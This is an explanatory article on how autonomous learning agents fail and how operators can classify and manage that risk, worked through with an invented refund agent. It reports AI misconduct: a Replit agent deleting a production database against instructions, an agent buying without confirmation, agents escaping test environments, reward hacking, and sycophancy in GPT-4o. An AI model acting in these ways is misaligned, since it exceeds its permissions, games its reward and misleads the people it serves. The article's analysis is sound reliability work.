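# How autonomous learning systems fail, and how to manage the risk

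## What an autonomous learning system is and when it has failed

An autonomous learning system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, and that acts without a person approving each action. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists cooling control in Google's data centres and parts of J.P. Morgan's electronic trading among the early uses. More recent examples are software agents that run on language models (the programs behind chatbots) and write code, manage databases or deal with customers. Such systems can fail by learning the wrong objective, behaving erratically, or gradually getting worse at work they once did well. The harm may come in one sudden event (an acute failure) or build up through many small errors (a chronic failure).

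### Learning from examples and from reward

Machine learning is useful for tasks that are hard to put into rules. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading a CT scan, which they contrast with a medical questionnaire, essentially a flowchart that a programmer can turn directly into code. With enough scans and the experts' diagnoses of them, an algorithm can adjust the numbers in a mathematical model, called parameters, until the model's answers resemble the experts'. In a neural network, the type of model behind most current systems, the main parameters are weights, which set how strongly each simple processing unit affects the units in the next layer. Training runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the rule that results, and the *International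 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the inner workings of today's models as still poorly understood. In practice, people find out what a system has learned mostly by watching what it does.

Many tasks have no answer key. For these a system can learn by trial and error, a method that researchers call reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state together with a reward, which is a number that comes from a reward function the designers chose. The rule that assigns an action to every state is the policy. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, give the standard definition of the best policy as the one with the highest expected value of

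r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Language models usually go through both kinds of training: first on enormous numbers of examples of text, then on rewards, some of which come from people's ratings of their answers.

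The training objective is the quantity that training increases. It is rarely what people actually want, but a measurable proxy for it. Whittlestone and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, assuming that scoring points would go along with winning. The agent learned to score highly by driving in circles and knocking over targets, and it never finished the race.

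The training distribution is the mix of situations in the training data, including how often each occurs. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the system will meet the same mix in use. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learned to pick one type of object from one place on a factory line. If the object were different or in another place, the arm would most likely be unable to adapt. But AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, met board positions that had never come up in its training and still played them at least as well as a human expert. New conditions alone therefore don't determine whether a system will fail, and testing is needed to find out.

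### What autonomy adds

A chatbot's user can notice a wrong answer before acting on it, but by the time a user notices an agent's mistake, the agent has already acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

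In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to settle 1,000 refund claims a day. A wrong decision costs the shop $40 on average, whether the agent pays a claim it should have refused or loses a customer by refusing a valid one. The agent can refund at most $200 per claim. Staff audit 100 random decisions a day, and the shop's engineers update the model every week using customer ratings.

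Nobody looks at the other 900 decisions. The arrangement is meant to work that way, but it removes the safeguard of having a person approve each step. Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a system that adjusts a building's energy use through so many small decisions that a person could not usefully review them even afterwards, and they consider what might replace approval. People can review decisions afterwards, watch the system at work and step in, or build limits into it from the start. The shop reviews decisions through its audit and limits the system with a $200 ceiling, but it has no live monitoring yet.

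An autonomous system is even harder to oversee when it learns while in use. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that real systems, unlike games, often have no separate place for practice, so the actions a learner tries out usually have consequences. In the shop, the agent would be practising on customers.

### Frozen systems and continuing learners

A frozen system's learned parameters stay fixed after release, while a continuing learner keeps updating them in use. The robot arm above was frozen. The refund agent is a continuing learner, though it learns in weekly steps. A frozen system cannot adjust when the world changes, so Whittlestone and colleagues expected most of the important applications of reinforcement learning to need some form of continual learning. But a continuing learner can learn bad behavior as readily as good, and it may do so faster than its overseers can follow.

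A system with frozen weights can still change its behaviour from one month to the next. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses the word harness for everything around the model: the standing instructions, accumulated memory, skill files and control code. Editing the harness takes little effort and has an immediate effect, without changing the weights. Meta-Harness, one of the methods the paper tests, lets an agent rewrite its own harness. Outside data can also change an agent's behaviour, as when an agent looks up a shop's returns policy before each decision and the shop updates that page.

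This kind of change can bring large gains and large losses. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent with an external memory received verdicts and corrections on its work, and its success rate on a single attempt rose to 2.6 times that of a version that could only consult a fixed store of documents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of such requests before it had any memories and 54.4% when it could use its own notes, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights in between. The test covered one model and one set of requests, so the figures show that the effect exists but give little idea of how common it is. Shao and colleagues also sketch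 a customer-service agent that has learned to associate refunds with good feedback and begins to offer refunds nobody asked for, much like the invented shop.

An agent's memory can be fixed or growing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares an agent that works from a store of past experience collected beforehand with one that assesses its own performance after each task and adds to the store as it goes. Only the second has a feedback loop. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "state" for any stored information that outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later decisions. Someone in charge of a system needs to know what state it carries from one task to the next and who or what can alter that state, and knowing that the model is frozen answers only a small part of this.

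### What a claim of reliability needs

An autonomous learning system can change in many places, so a bare claim that it is reliable, or 98% accurate, means little. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt engineers' methods for assessing machinery to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence that is still current.

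The definition of failure has to cover how the system works as well as what it produces. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy as a failure even when the task ends well, and they also count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning. A system that detects that it lacks the information it needs and passes the case to a person has succeeded. By this standard, a refund agent that reads another customer's order history while issuing a correct refund has failed, but one that passes a doubtful claim to a member of staff has not. An agent that passed on every claim would be of no use, so the shop would also want to count the handovers.

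The definition must also apply to the whole system. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The resulting action is wrong even though each part did roughly what it was meant to do.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that a performance claim covers. Its definition should include how much change the operator expects and what kinds of hostile behaviour the system should withstand. There is no claim to test outside the envelope, so a vague envelope benefits the seller more than the buyer.

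Pan and colleagues fill in a complete case for self-driving cars on trial in California, and the same headings fit the shop:

| Element | California road tests, after Pan and colleagues | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the state's testing rules | Settling refund claims under the shop's written policy |
| Operating envelope | Public roads in California, December 2017 to November 2019, four manufacturers | Claims of up to $200 from the shop's own customers, with the current order database |
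| Failure | An exit from autonomous mode, whether or not a crash follows | A decision contrary to the policy, or a forbidden step on the way to a correct one |
| Measure | Exits per mile | Wrong decisions per 100 audited |
| Known limit | Hazardous driving with no takeover goes uncounted | The audit covers one decision in ten |

The table uses a rate because the number of exits from autonomous mode depends partly on how far the cars drove. Waymo's cars had 224 exits in the period and Zoox's had 58, but Waymo had 0.083 exits per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times Waymo's rate. Pan and colleagues used cars as their example because these records exist. They had no comparable field log of software agents that recorded each failure against the amount of work done.

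Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about a system remains valid only while the conditions under which it was gathered stay materially the same, and that a change to the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow requires retesting whatever the change affects. They would treat every lasting update a system makes to itself as a repair, giving it a version number and comparing failures before and after.

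This rule is demanding for the shop. Each weekly version of the agent runs for seven days and collects 700 audited decisions. If 14 of those turn out wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, plus or minus about one percentage point, and by the time the shop knows this, the engineers are replacing that version with the next. The shop could pool several weeks to get a more precise figure, but only by assuming that the updates made no difference, which is what it wants to find out. It also can't easily limit the retest to the parts an update affects, because a change to the weights may alter any behaviour. Updating less often would give the shop better evidence about each version.

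### Hazard, failure, severity and risk

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. For the refund agent, hazards include a new product line, a group of fraudsters, and the agent's own weekly update. A failure is a departure from the intended function as the operator has defined it. Hazards often pass without causing a failure, and some failures do no harm because an auditor catches them in time. Severity is the amount of harm when a failure occurs, and risk combines severity with probability.

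The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first term is the probability that the system breaks one of the conditions set for it, and the second is the average harm when it does. Rabanser and colleagues, who trace the formula to work by Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, score severity from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. The shop can measure severity in dollars. If 2% of its agent's decisions are wrong and each wrong decision does an average of $40 in harm, the risk is 0.02 × $40, or 80 cents a claim. At 1,000 claims a day, that is $800 a day.

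Because the formula multiplies two averages, it can assign the same risk to agents that fail very differently. Imagine a second agent that decides every claim correctly on 249 days out of 250, and on the remaining day wrongly pays the full $200 on all 1,000 claims. That day costs $200,000, which also averages $800 a day. Auditors would find about two mistakes a day from the first agent, but probably none from the second for months. Pan and colleagues expect agents to lean towards the second pattern, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An average severity calculated from ordinary days would then be far too low. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The formula is good for comparing everyday losses, but for rare ones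 the operator needs to know the worst case as well as the mean.

The refund agent could fail in any of the three main ways. If it learned the wrong objective, it would approve claims because approval earns good ratings, regardless of the shop's policy. If it were erratic, it would pay a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday, or change its decision because the customer wrote "parcel" instead of "package". If its performance declined, its share of wrong decisions would rise from 2% over the months as products and frauds became less like those in the claims it had learned from. The weekly updates might not help, since a fraudster who gets his refund has no reason to leave a bad rating.

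## Classifying a failure by its cause and by how fast it does harm

The cause of a failure doesn't settle how fast the harm arrives. A system can get slowly worse for a year and then do nearly all its damage in one weekend. "Gradual decline" describes the performance, while "chronic" describes the harm. It therefore helps to classify each failure twice, once by cause and once by time course. The refund agent could fail in all six of the resulting ways:

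| Cause | Acute | Chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The agent has learned to pay anyone who threatens a bad rating. The trick spreads online, and 1,000 false claims of $200 arrive in one night. | The agent approves ten doubtful claims a day because approval earns good ratings. |
| Erratic behaviour | In about one run in 100,000, the agent refunds every open order instead of the one in the claim. | A few times a day, the agent refuses a claim after paying an identical one. |
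| Gradual decline | The agent has become unreliable on one rarely returned product. A recall then brings 3,000 claims for it in a weekend. | The agent's error rate climbs from 2% to 4% over a year. |

Suppose the recalled product is a kettle. The shop normally gets five claims a day for it, and the agent's error rate on those claims has risen from 2% to 30% since the maker changed the design. That adds 1.4 wrong decisions a day to the usual 20, too few for the auditors to notice. When the recall brings in 3,000 claims, the agent gets 900 of them wrong, which costs the shop $36,000. By contrast, the agent whose error rate climbs evenly from 2% to 4% over a year makes an average of ten extra mistakes a day. No single day seems unusual, but the extra mistakes cost the shop $146,000 over the year.

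Engineers need to know what caused a failure so they can repair it. How fast the failure does harm matters more to the people who run the system day to day, because that determines whether they can wait for next week's audit.

### Four questions to ask about a failure

An operator can usually place a failure by asking:

1. Do repeated runs agree?
2. Did the system ever work?
3. What changed?
4. Could a single event be intolerable?

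To check whether repeated runs agree, the engineers restore the version, memory and data that the agent had at the time, switch off real payments, and rerun the failed claim, both word for word and with trivial changes of wording. If the outcomes vary, the agent is erratic. If it makes the same mistake every time, the failure has another cause. Nobody would expect reruns of ordinary software to differ. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the safety standard it discusses considers only systematic errors in software, whereas machine-learning models have both systematic and random errors. A handful of reruns can mislead, though, because an agent that gets a claim wrong nine times in ten will still give the same wrong answer in all ten of ten reruns about 35% of the time. Error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variation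 between runs.

To find out whether the system ever worked on the kind of case that failed, the engineers can look up old decisions on similar claims, or run the failed claim through an earlier version if they kept one. If the agent never handled such claims correctly, its performance hasn't declined. It may have learned the wrong objective, or it may never have had the information it needed, and these two failures look much the same.

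If the agent used to work, something must have changed. It could be the weights, the instructions, the stored memory, the data the agent looks up, or the customers and products themselves. The cause may still be a wrong objective, because an agent that keeps learning can pick one up from its updates.

The last question is how much harm a failure could do and whether it could be undone, and an operator should ask it before anything has gone wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) sorts uses of agents into four tiers, largely by whether people could undo the damage. Healthcare and critical infrastructure are in the top tier because harm there may be irreversible. Financial account management is one tier down because harm there is serious but recoverable. The tiers are a starting point, since the amount at stake still depends on the particular system. One wrong refund costs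 the shop at most $200, but the agent could issue thousands of refunds before anyone looks. The owner needs to know the most the agent could pay out before someone stopped it.

Suppose that in March the auditors notice the agent approving claims made after the shop's 30-day deadline. The engineers rerun 20 of these claims ten times each, and the agent approves 19 of them every time, so the mistake is consistent. January's version refuses the same claims. The policy page hasn't changed since then, and the customers are much the same. But every weekly update has trained the agent on ratings, and customers whose late claims succeeded left five stars. The agent has learned a wrong objective while in use. The failure is chronic for now, because only about eight late claims arrive each day and none is worth more than $200. If customers begin telling each other about it, the shop will have to reassess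 how fast the failure does harm.

### Two failures with the same expected loss

The shop can't replace this classification by estimating the expected loss from each failure and fixing the largest first. That approach has the same problem as the comparison of the two agents that each cost $800 a day. Suppose one fault causes 1,000 extra wrong decisions a year at $40 each. Another carries a 1% chance each year that the agent will pay 20,000 false claims at the full $200, a loss of $4 million. Both have an expected loss of $40,000 a year.

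Over ten years, the first fault will cost the shop close to $400,000. The second has about a 90% chance of costing nothing and a 10% chance of costing $4 million or more. If the shop makes $1 million a year in profit, it can absorb the first loss, but the second could put it out of business.

The shop can check the first estimate because its audit will catch about 100 of the 1,000 extra mistakes in a year, on top of the roughly 730 expected from a 2% error rate. That increase is detectable over a year, but not over a week. The 1% figure is closer to a guess. If the true chance were 2%, the expected loss would double, but the shop would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without an event. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that the chance is 1% rather than 2%.

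Spending money on one fault may not reduce the harm from the other. Better training data might halve the extra mistakes, and the audit would eventually show whether it had. A $100,000 limit on daily refunds would stop a flood of false claims long before refunds reached $4 million, but a few extra wrong decisions a day would never trigger it.

The same difficulty arises in failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a method engineers use to list the ways each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Pan and colleagues include an FMEA with twelve failure modes. For each one they give typical causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls that could prevent or limit it. They don't score the modes, but many FMEAs score severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three to get a priority number. A row for the kettle, adapted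 from their entry on drift and with invented scores, might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Signal | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on a changed product | Maker alters the kettle, and the agent goes by the old design | More errors on recent kettle claims, while old test claims still come out right | Staff decide kettle claims until engineers retest the agent | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 |

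These scores fit an ordinary day with five claims. A recall would be rarer, more expensive and harder to see coming, so its scores might be 7, 2 and 9, which also multiply to 126. If the two cases share a row, whoever fills it in has to choose one set of scores and leave out the other. They should have separate rows, and a team that ranks its rows should consider severity before the product of the scores.

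### Where the distinction comes from

Manufacturers made a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for the Bell telephone companies, separated two sources of variation in a factory's output, which engineers now usually call common causes and special causes. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present and make each item differ slightly from the next. Special causes are occasional, particular events, such as a tool wearing out or a bad batch of metal arriving. Someone who looks for a special cause behind every fluctuation wastes effort and may make the process worse by adjusting it needlessly. At a 2% error rate, an audit of 100 claims will find no mistakes on some days and five on others, and neither result means that the agent has changed. To reduce variation from common causes, the shop would have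 to improve the process itself.

Shewhart's distinction differs slightly from the one between acute and chronic. The agent that once in 100,000 runs refunds every open order may do so from a common cause, because it could happen in any run, but the harm is still acute.

Joseph Juran, a quality consultant who wrote from the 1950s onwards, came closer when he distinguished sporadic from chronic quality problems. A sporadic problem is a sudden departure from the usual level, remedied by restoring that level. A problem is chronic when the usual level is itself too poor, and managers have often stopped seeing it as a problem. If the refund agent's error rate jumped from 2% to 6% one Tuesday, Juran would have called the jump sporadic and the underlying 2% chronic. Undoing Tuesday's change would bring the rate back down to 2% but no lower.

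Engineers who diagnose faults in machinery often sort them into three classes: an abrupt fault appears as a sudden change, an incipient fault develops slowly, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. *Robust AI*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning systems, similarly classifies computer hardware faults as transient, permanent or intermittent. These classes describe the fault, not its consequences. A crack in a turbine blade is an incipient fault for months, but the harm comes all at once when the blade breaks. The kettle failure also developed slowly and then did its harm all at once.

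The terms acute and chronic come from medicine and are not standard for AI failures. Writers on much larger risks have used similar pairs. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but speed is not one of the seven dimensions he uses to describe risks. He does mention a European scheme that considers "high velocity" when selecting systemic risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an AI system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse. In the accumulative case the damage builds slowly but the end is sudden, so even at that scale a single catastrophe can involve both time courses.

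### Other ways to classify failures

Most published schemes leave time out because they have other purposes. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to give software developers, security teams, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. They list 11 intentional failures, in which someone attacks the system, and six unintentional ones, which include reward hacking (doing well on the stated reward but not on the true one) and changes in the environment. Their scheme is good for deciding who should respond. For example, seven of the 11 attacks require no unauthorised access in the traditional sense, which matters if a law defines hacking as unauthorised access. The scheme is less useful for choosing a repair. They deliberately don't prescribe technical remedies, because the right defence depends on the situation. If fraudsters give five stars to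 every refund they obtain falsely, they are attacking the system through its training data. Honest customers who rate generous refunds highly could teach the agent the same bad habit. The shop would call the police only about the fraudsters, but it would have to change how it uses ratings in both cases.

Intent can also be hard to determine. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, began producing racist messages within hours of its release in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues give it as an example of an attack, whereas Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, code it as accidental. Both make sense, since the users meant to corrupt Tay and Microsoft didn't mean to let them. Where people can agree on intent, most incidents seem to be unintentional. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*,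 found some degree of malice in eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also draws on that database and divides six mechanisms of harm into intentional and unintentional. "AI failures" is one of the six, so an operator would still need another scheme to classify failures.

Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures by their consequences, the degree of human intention, how preventable they were, and the stage of the product's life at which the problem entered. This suits a review after an incident, when an organisation wants to know what it should have caught and when. But they code both the fatal crash of an Uber test car, whose software dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, and a model for grading New York City teachers that produced essentially random results as negligent, preventable with some difficulty,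 and introduced in testing. Only the type of consequence differs. The crash killed someone in a moment, while the grading model did harm gradually with each grade it gave, so the kinds of monitoring that might have caught these failures would have had little in common.

Pan and colleagues sort failures by where in the system they arise. Their four levels are:

- technical components, such as a wrong prediction or an outdated document
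- the operating loop, such as a skipped check or endless retries
- the agent's conduct, such as an action it had no permission to take
- the network of agents and its governance

These levels help in assigning repairs, because different teams tend to be responsible for different levels. A severe incident may involve all four. Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems without permission, and exposed weak oversight of the test.

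*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a separate list of failures for each system from records of its runs. It groups them by where the fix belongs: in the software around the agents, in the role assigned to an agent, or in the agent's knowledge of the task. It also rejects the idea that there is a true classification for researchers to discover. That seems right, so an operator can use several schemes at once. The shop might use the two axes to decide how to monitor its agent and Pan's levels to decide who fixes it.

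### Mixed causes and relative time scales

One objection to the strict division into six cells is that real incidents rarely stay in one. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) divide AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware up to the coordination of agents, and describe how faults spread between them. For example, a momentary, unnoticed memory error in a processor can corrupt a model's weights and cause systematic mistakes that may do harm for months.

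Engineers ran into the reverse in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their own model of the machine they control. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem known as bursting. While the machine runs steadily, its signals carry too little information for the controller to estimate the model's coefficients correctly, so the estimates drift. Nothing seems wrong for a long time, and then the controller suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing information, so the estimates recover and the controller becomes stable again. Because this slow decline ends in a sudden failure that seems to fix itself, an engineer who inspects the controller afterward might find nothing to repair.

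Williams and Yampolskiy describe how people drift as well. In "practical drift", an organisation's everyday practice slowly moves away from its written procedures, often because the shortcuts are efficient and nothing bad has happened yet. The shop's auditors, for example, might start skipping kettle claims because those take longest to check. Given cases like these, Williams and Yampolskiy prefer to examine the properties of a system that make accidents likely instead of looking for a single root cause.

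They have a good case against attributing a whole incident to one cause. We can still classify each contributing failure separately, and doing so is usually worthwhile because each may need its own repair. After the recall, the shop would have to retrain the agent on the new kettle, get its auditors to follow the sampling rule, and decide how many claims of one type the agent may settle in a day. Fixing any one of these would have reduced the loss, and the shop does not need to decide which was the real cause.

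The other objection is that "fast" and "slow" are relative. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, computer trading contributed to a fall of about 9% in the Dow Jones share index that, by Scott and Yampolskiy's account, lasted 36 minutes. That is a very short time for a regulator but a very long one for a trading program. For managing a system, it makes sense to compare the speed of a failure with the time the operator needs to notice and stop it. If the shop needs a day, it should treat any failure that does most of its harm within a day as acute, because nobody will be able to intervene in time. A shop that can stop its agent within five minutes might have plenty of time to deal with the same failure. The drawback is that two companies may classify identical failures differently, so anyone comparing their records would need to know how quickly each can respond.

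### A study that found most failures sudden

The choice of time scale strongly affects how to read a recent result. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of software agents at work. It classed 1,292 of 1,329 failures (97%) as sudden in logs from SWE-agent, a coding agent, and 100% in a second set of coding logs, SWE-smith. It concluded that monitors should look for specific patterns of behaviour, such as looping, rather than a gradual decline in performance. If that applied to agents in general, an operator could largely ignore chronic failures.

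It doesn't, because of what they measured. They first reduced each log to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and submit. From many such sequences they built a map with one point for each type of action and an arrow wherever one action had followed another, leaving out most arrows that appeared only once. They could then take any run and check how far the map could follow it. The measure, called replay fitness, is

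fitness = k / T

where T is the number of steps in the run and k is the number the map can follow. A run of 50 steps that fits the map throughout scores 1, and one that the map can follow for only 40 steps scores 0.8. A failure counted as gradual if fitness got progressively worse during the run, and as sudden if the change was abrupt.

Replay fitness is a poor measure of whether an agent is doing well. Average fitness on held-out test runs was at least 0.997 in every dataset, and Cho and colleagues found that fitness alone distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. An agent can make only permitted moves and still make no progress. Because the score is almost always 1, it also has little room to decline gradually, so the 97% may be due in large part to the choice of measure.

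Other results in the same paper show trouble building up during runs. Failed SWE-agent runs began to differ from successful ones about 9% of the way through. Failed runs contained an average of 54.8 loops, against 25.3 in successful runs, and 44% of them got stuck editing over and over. An operator watching for repeated loops could have stopped many of these runs early. Watching for specific patterns is therefore reasonable advice for a single run, although "sudden" is a poor description of many of the failures.

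The study cannot show decline over months, because it examined how each failure developed within a single task, and its map does not reflect the order of the runs. Suppose the refund agent's error rate rose from 2% in January to 4% in December. Each wrong refund might still look sudden in its own log, so the shop could classify every failure as sudden without noticing the rise. To see it, the shop would have to compare December's decisions with January's.

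## Checking whether the system has learned the wrong objective

The shop's engineers know that their agent approves late claims every time and that January's version refused them. They don't yet know what the agent has learned. It may simply ignore the 30-day deadline. Or it may pay any customer who seems likely to leave a good rating, in which case late claims are only the part of the problem that the auditors saw.

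A system can learn a wrong objective in two ways. The reward may be a poor proxy for what the designers want, so training teaches the system to exploit the difference. Or the reward may be right, but the intended goal always coincides in training with something easier to learn, and the system learns that instead. The reward helps to tell these apart. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a system that exploits a poor proxy scores well on its reward, while one that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores badly on it once conditions change. The refund agent's ratings have risen since January, so the engineers should suspect the proxy.

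### When the reward is a poor proxy

The boat-race agent is the standard early example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to reach the three targets there just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

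People who play the game generally try to win the race, but during training the system also tries behaviour no human player would bother with, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Anyone watching only the training figures would have seen steady improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how proxy and true value diverge. Language models often learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

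They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two differ. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

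best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n, true value peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, true value peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers true value to 0.6, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

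Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then

expected true value = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true value, so true value rises more slowly than the score but still rises. Gao and colleagues blame the fall in true value mainly on answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will reward length even where extra length has stopped helping. The same could happen with the refund agent. Training it a little towards good ratings might teach it to answer politely and settle valid claims quickly, which the shop wants, but training it harder would teach it that paying invalid claims also earns good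 ratings.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The work has two main limits. It uses a gold model in place of a person, and its curves leave out any difference between what people choose when comparing answers and what they really want.

Later work has mostly extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving that model out doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grew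 roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm. More data helps only slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 22%. Even that assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. The shop's ratings favour overpayment, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

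### Learning from users' ratings after release

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

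Several checks before release failed to stop the update. The model did well on the standard test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the user approval that the update had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

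The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

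The shop's position is worse than OpenAI's in one respect, because its customers are judging a decision about whether to give them money. OpenAI's users had some reason to want the advice they were judging to be good. The shop's agent learns from its customers' verdicts every week.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it and rewarded them only for getting the coin, which was the intended goal. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them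 to pursue the wrong goal.

Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn, or whichever gives more frequent signs of progress. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they needed.

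It takes some care to find out which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, or just to go right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it had learned to go right.

A success rate can also mislead if we don't know how often a system would succeed while ignoring the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then placed the coins at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent, since coins often lie in the way. The small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

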